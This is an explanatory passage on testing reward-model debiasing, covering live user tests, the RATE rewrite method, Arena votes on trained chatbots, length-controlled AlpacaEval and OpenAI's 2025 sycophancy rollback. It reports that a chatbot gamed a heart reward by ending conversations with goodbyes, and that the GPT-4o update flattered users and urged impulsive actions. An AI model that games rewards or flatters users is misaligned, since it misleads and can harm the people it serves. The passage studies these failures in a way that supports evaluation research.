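Han and colleagues then trained two versions with the heart reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to one of these versions or to a baseline. The version with a small weight on the heart reward received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the version with a larger weight received 28% more. Their scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% and 16%, respectively.

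The version with the larger weight also learned to say goodbye too often. "Bye" appeared in 2.8% of its messages, compared with 0.72% for the baseline, and it sometimes tried to end a conversation for no reason. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, partly because users often give one at the end of a pleasant conversation. A goodbye can therefore accompany satisfaction without causing it, and the reward model could not separate the two. The 28% increase in hearts is a real effect, but some of it may come from prompting users to leave a heart.

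Live tests also need many prompts because feedback is sparse. Only about one message in 1,000 receives a heart, so an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase would require about 1.6 million prompts in each group. Han and colleagues had about a million per group and calculated a p-value of 0.034 for the 9.7% increase, treating every prompt as independent. But they had randomised users, who may each send many prompts. If this grouping raised the variance of the estimate by 17%, the increase would no longer be significant at the 5% level. The 28% increase would lose significance only if the variance were about nine times as large.

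Only a company with many users can run such a test, and some users will get a worse reply than usual. The test also leaves one kind of confounding in place, since users still write their own prompts. It measures the opinions of only those users who react, so a change that makes satisfied users more willing to react with a heart could look like an improvement in the replies.

### Changing one feature of a reply

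A reward model's average scores for long and short replies can differ for reasons other than length. To isolate the effect of one feature, researchers can change it and leave the rest of the reply alone:

ATE = E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))]

R is the reward, x is the prompt, and y(1) and y(0) are versions of one reply with and without the feature. A language model can write the version missing from the data, but it tends to change more than the feature.

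*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for these unwanted changes by rewriting every reply twice, first to switch the feature and then to switch it back. It compares the scores of the two rewrites and does not use the original's score.

In one example, a film review full of typos begins with a vowel, and the reward model scores it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrites it to begin with a consonant but also fixes the typos, and the score rises to −5.6. A second rewrite restores the initial vowel but not the typos, and the score stays at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, which is more plausible.

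Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must add to the effects of the other features. The first assumption may fail when the rewrites change a reply's length. A language model might invent details when it lengthens a reply and remove a necessary warning when it shortens one, and these changes would not cancel.

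The researchers validated RATE on semi-synthetic data. They added typos only to reviews that begin with a vowel, since the true effect of starting with a vowel should be close to zero. As they added more typos, the simple comparison of averages and the single rewrite gave increasingly negative estimates, but RATE's estimate stayed near zero. This test has the usual weakness of a planted bias, because GPT-4o fixes typos when rewriting in either direction and so satisfies RATE's first assumption almost perfectly. The researchers also measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should be very small. As they strengthened the correlation between length and positive sentiment, RATE's estimate again stayed near zero, while the single rewrite's estimate drifted slightly.

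On real reward models, RATE found much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from how researchers measured it. They also tested OffsetBias, a reward model designed to correct length bias and other faults in an earlier model, FsfairX. The improvement on length was smaller than it had seemed, and the correction may have introduced a penalty for complexity, which a developer who checked only length would have missed.

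Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice for RATE cost only about $60. But nobody can fully verify that a rewrite changed only the intended feature, and RATE measures the feature's effect on a reward model's scores rather than on people's preferences.

Researchers could compare a reward model with real users by showing people the same pairs of rewrites that the model scored. If the model scores the longer version 0.4 higher, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that about 60% of people will choose it. If only 52% do, the model overvalues length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar similarly propose collecting training data on pairs of replies that differ in a single feature, balanced across different groups of users.

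Researchers still use single rewrites, which can mislead. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, trained a network to reconstruct the prompt from a reply, reasoning that padding and flattery contain little information about the question. They then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 300 preferred replies in a different style, and the network's reconstruction error was lower for the original in up to 87.7% of cases. Some of that success could come from recognising traces of GPT-4o-mini's writing. Rewriting the replies a second time, back to the original style, would help check this.

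### Letting people judge the trained chatbot

A reward model matters mainly for the chatbot it is used to train, so the most direct test is to train two chatbots that differ only in whether the reward was debiased, and let people compare their replies without knowing which is which. This test doesn't assume that accuracy on existing replies predicts what happens in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that accuracy is too coarse a measure because errors vary in how they affect training. For example, ranking two terrible replies in the wrong order may do no harm if the chatbot never writes anything like them.

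Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran an experiment of this kind to develop the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark. Nine reward models each scored 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers used the scores to make nine sets of preferred and rejected replies and trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set. They put the nine chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between replies from two anonymous models. In six days they collected 12,190 votes on these chatbots and three unmodified models.

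| Reward model used in training | Arena score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| OffsetBias | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| None (the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

The chatbot trained with OffsetBias scored 22 points more than the original, which corresponds to winning about 53% of the votes between them. This shows that training with a debiased reward model can produce a chatbot people prefer, but not that the debiasing caused the improvement. FsfairX, the earlier model that OffsetBias was meant to correct, was not among the nine. Including it would have given a much better test of the debiasing, though still an imperfect one if the two reward models differ in other ways.

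Frick and colleagues also looked for cheaper measures that predict the votes. Accuracy on human preferences predicted them best, and the final benchmark correlated at 0.77 with the chatbots' Arena results. With only nine chatbots, a rough 95% interval for that correlation runs from 0.22 to 0.95. A reward model's score on its weakest category of prompts tended to predict the votes better than its average score, perhaps because training exploits the reward model's weaknesses. Among these models, scores on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes.

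The researchers tested only nine reward models because, they say, the full procedure is extremely expensive. They also used only one base model and one training method, which learns from a fixed set of replies. This gives a chatbot fewer chances to learn to exploit the reward model's errors than training that keeps generating new replies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) extends the comparison to PPO, which does generate new replies during training, and to picking the best-scoring reply from several. It reports that its benchmark predicts the results better than other benchmarks do.

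### Checking an automatic judge against human votes

Most researchers use a language model to judge the trained chatbot because human judges cost more. These models have biases too, and Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) applied causal debiasing to one of them in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's replies to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The baseline model's own win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed.

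They predicted the judge's choices with a logistic regression:

P(chatbot wins) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

The length term depends on the difference in length between the two replies, and setting it to zero gives the expected win rate at equal lengths. For example, if the length term is 0.6 and the other two terms add up to 0.2, setting it to zero lowers the predicted win rate from 69% to 55%. After this correction, the concise and detailed versions of the baseline scored 41.9% and 51.6%, so the judge was much harder to manipulate.

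Dubois and colleagues then compared the rankings of 38 chatbots with votes on Chatbot Arena. The correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, and the evidence for an improvement is suggestive (p = 0.07). This is one of the few cases where researchers have checked a causal correction against many real users' choices. On a different set of nine models, *Auto-Arena* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.82 for the corrected version. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because rankings of a few similar chatbots are harder to reproduce than rankings that include both very good and very bad ones.

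The correction may also remove some real quality, since a reply can be longer because it answers more of the question. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) show how much this choice matters in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. They debiased a reward model by holding constant the activity of neurons that track features such as length and bold text. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with different versions of the reward model FsfairX and scored the resulting models on AlpacaEval.

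| Version of FsfairX | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 49.7% | 37.8% | 2,368 |
| With a simple penalty for length | 46.9% | 44.0% | 1,881 |
| With neurons fixed | 51.2% | 39.5% | 2,345 |

The neuron method has the best ordinary win rate, but the simple penalty has the best length-controlled one, so which method looks better depends on how much of the preference for longer replies is a bias. Shinoda and colleagues used only language models as judges, so their results cannot settle this. They also found that a much larger reward model with the best benchmark accuracy often produced worse chatbots than smaller debiased reward models did, which is another reason to test the chatbot itself. Having people vote between the chatbots in the table's last two rows would at least show which one they prefer.

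### When approval is the biased measure

Even a well-run experiment with real users can favour the wrong chatbot if it measures the wrong outcome. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days later.

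OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline tests of the update generally looked good, and that the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the experts' doubts and released the update.

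The training and the A/B tests relied partly on the same kind of evidence. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The A/B tests also measured these ratings, along with users' preferences between replies and how they used the chatbot. Randomising the tests could not show that approval was a poor measure of whether the replies were good for users.

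The same problem could affect every experiment in this section that treats people's choices as the correct answer. If people prefer flattery, a reward model that stops rewarding it may predict their choices less accurately and produce a chatbot that loses votes. Measuring a longer-term outcome does not necessarily help. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more were more likely to return in their second week, but flattery may also bring people back.

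A test of debiasing therefore needs some outcomes that do not depend on users' approval. Researchers could ask the chatbot questions with known answers and add a mistaken opinion from the user to a random half of them. The drop in correct answers would measure how much the chatbot defers to the user. For personal advice, which has no answer key, experts could judge the replies without seeing the users' ratings. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.
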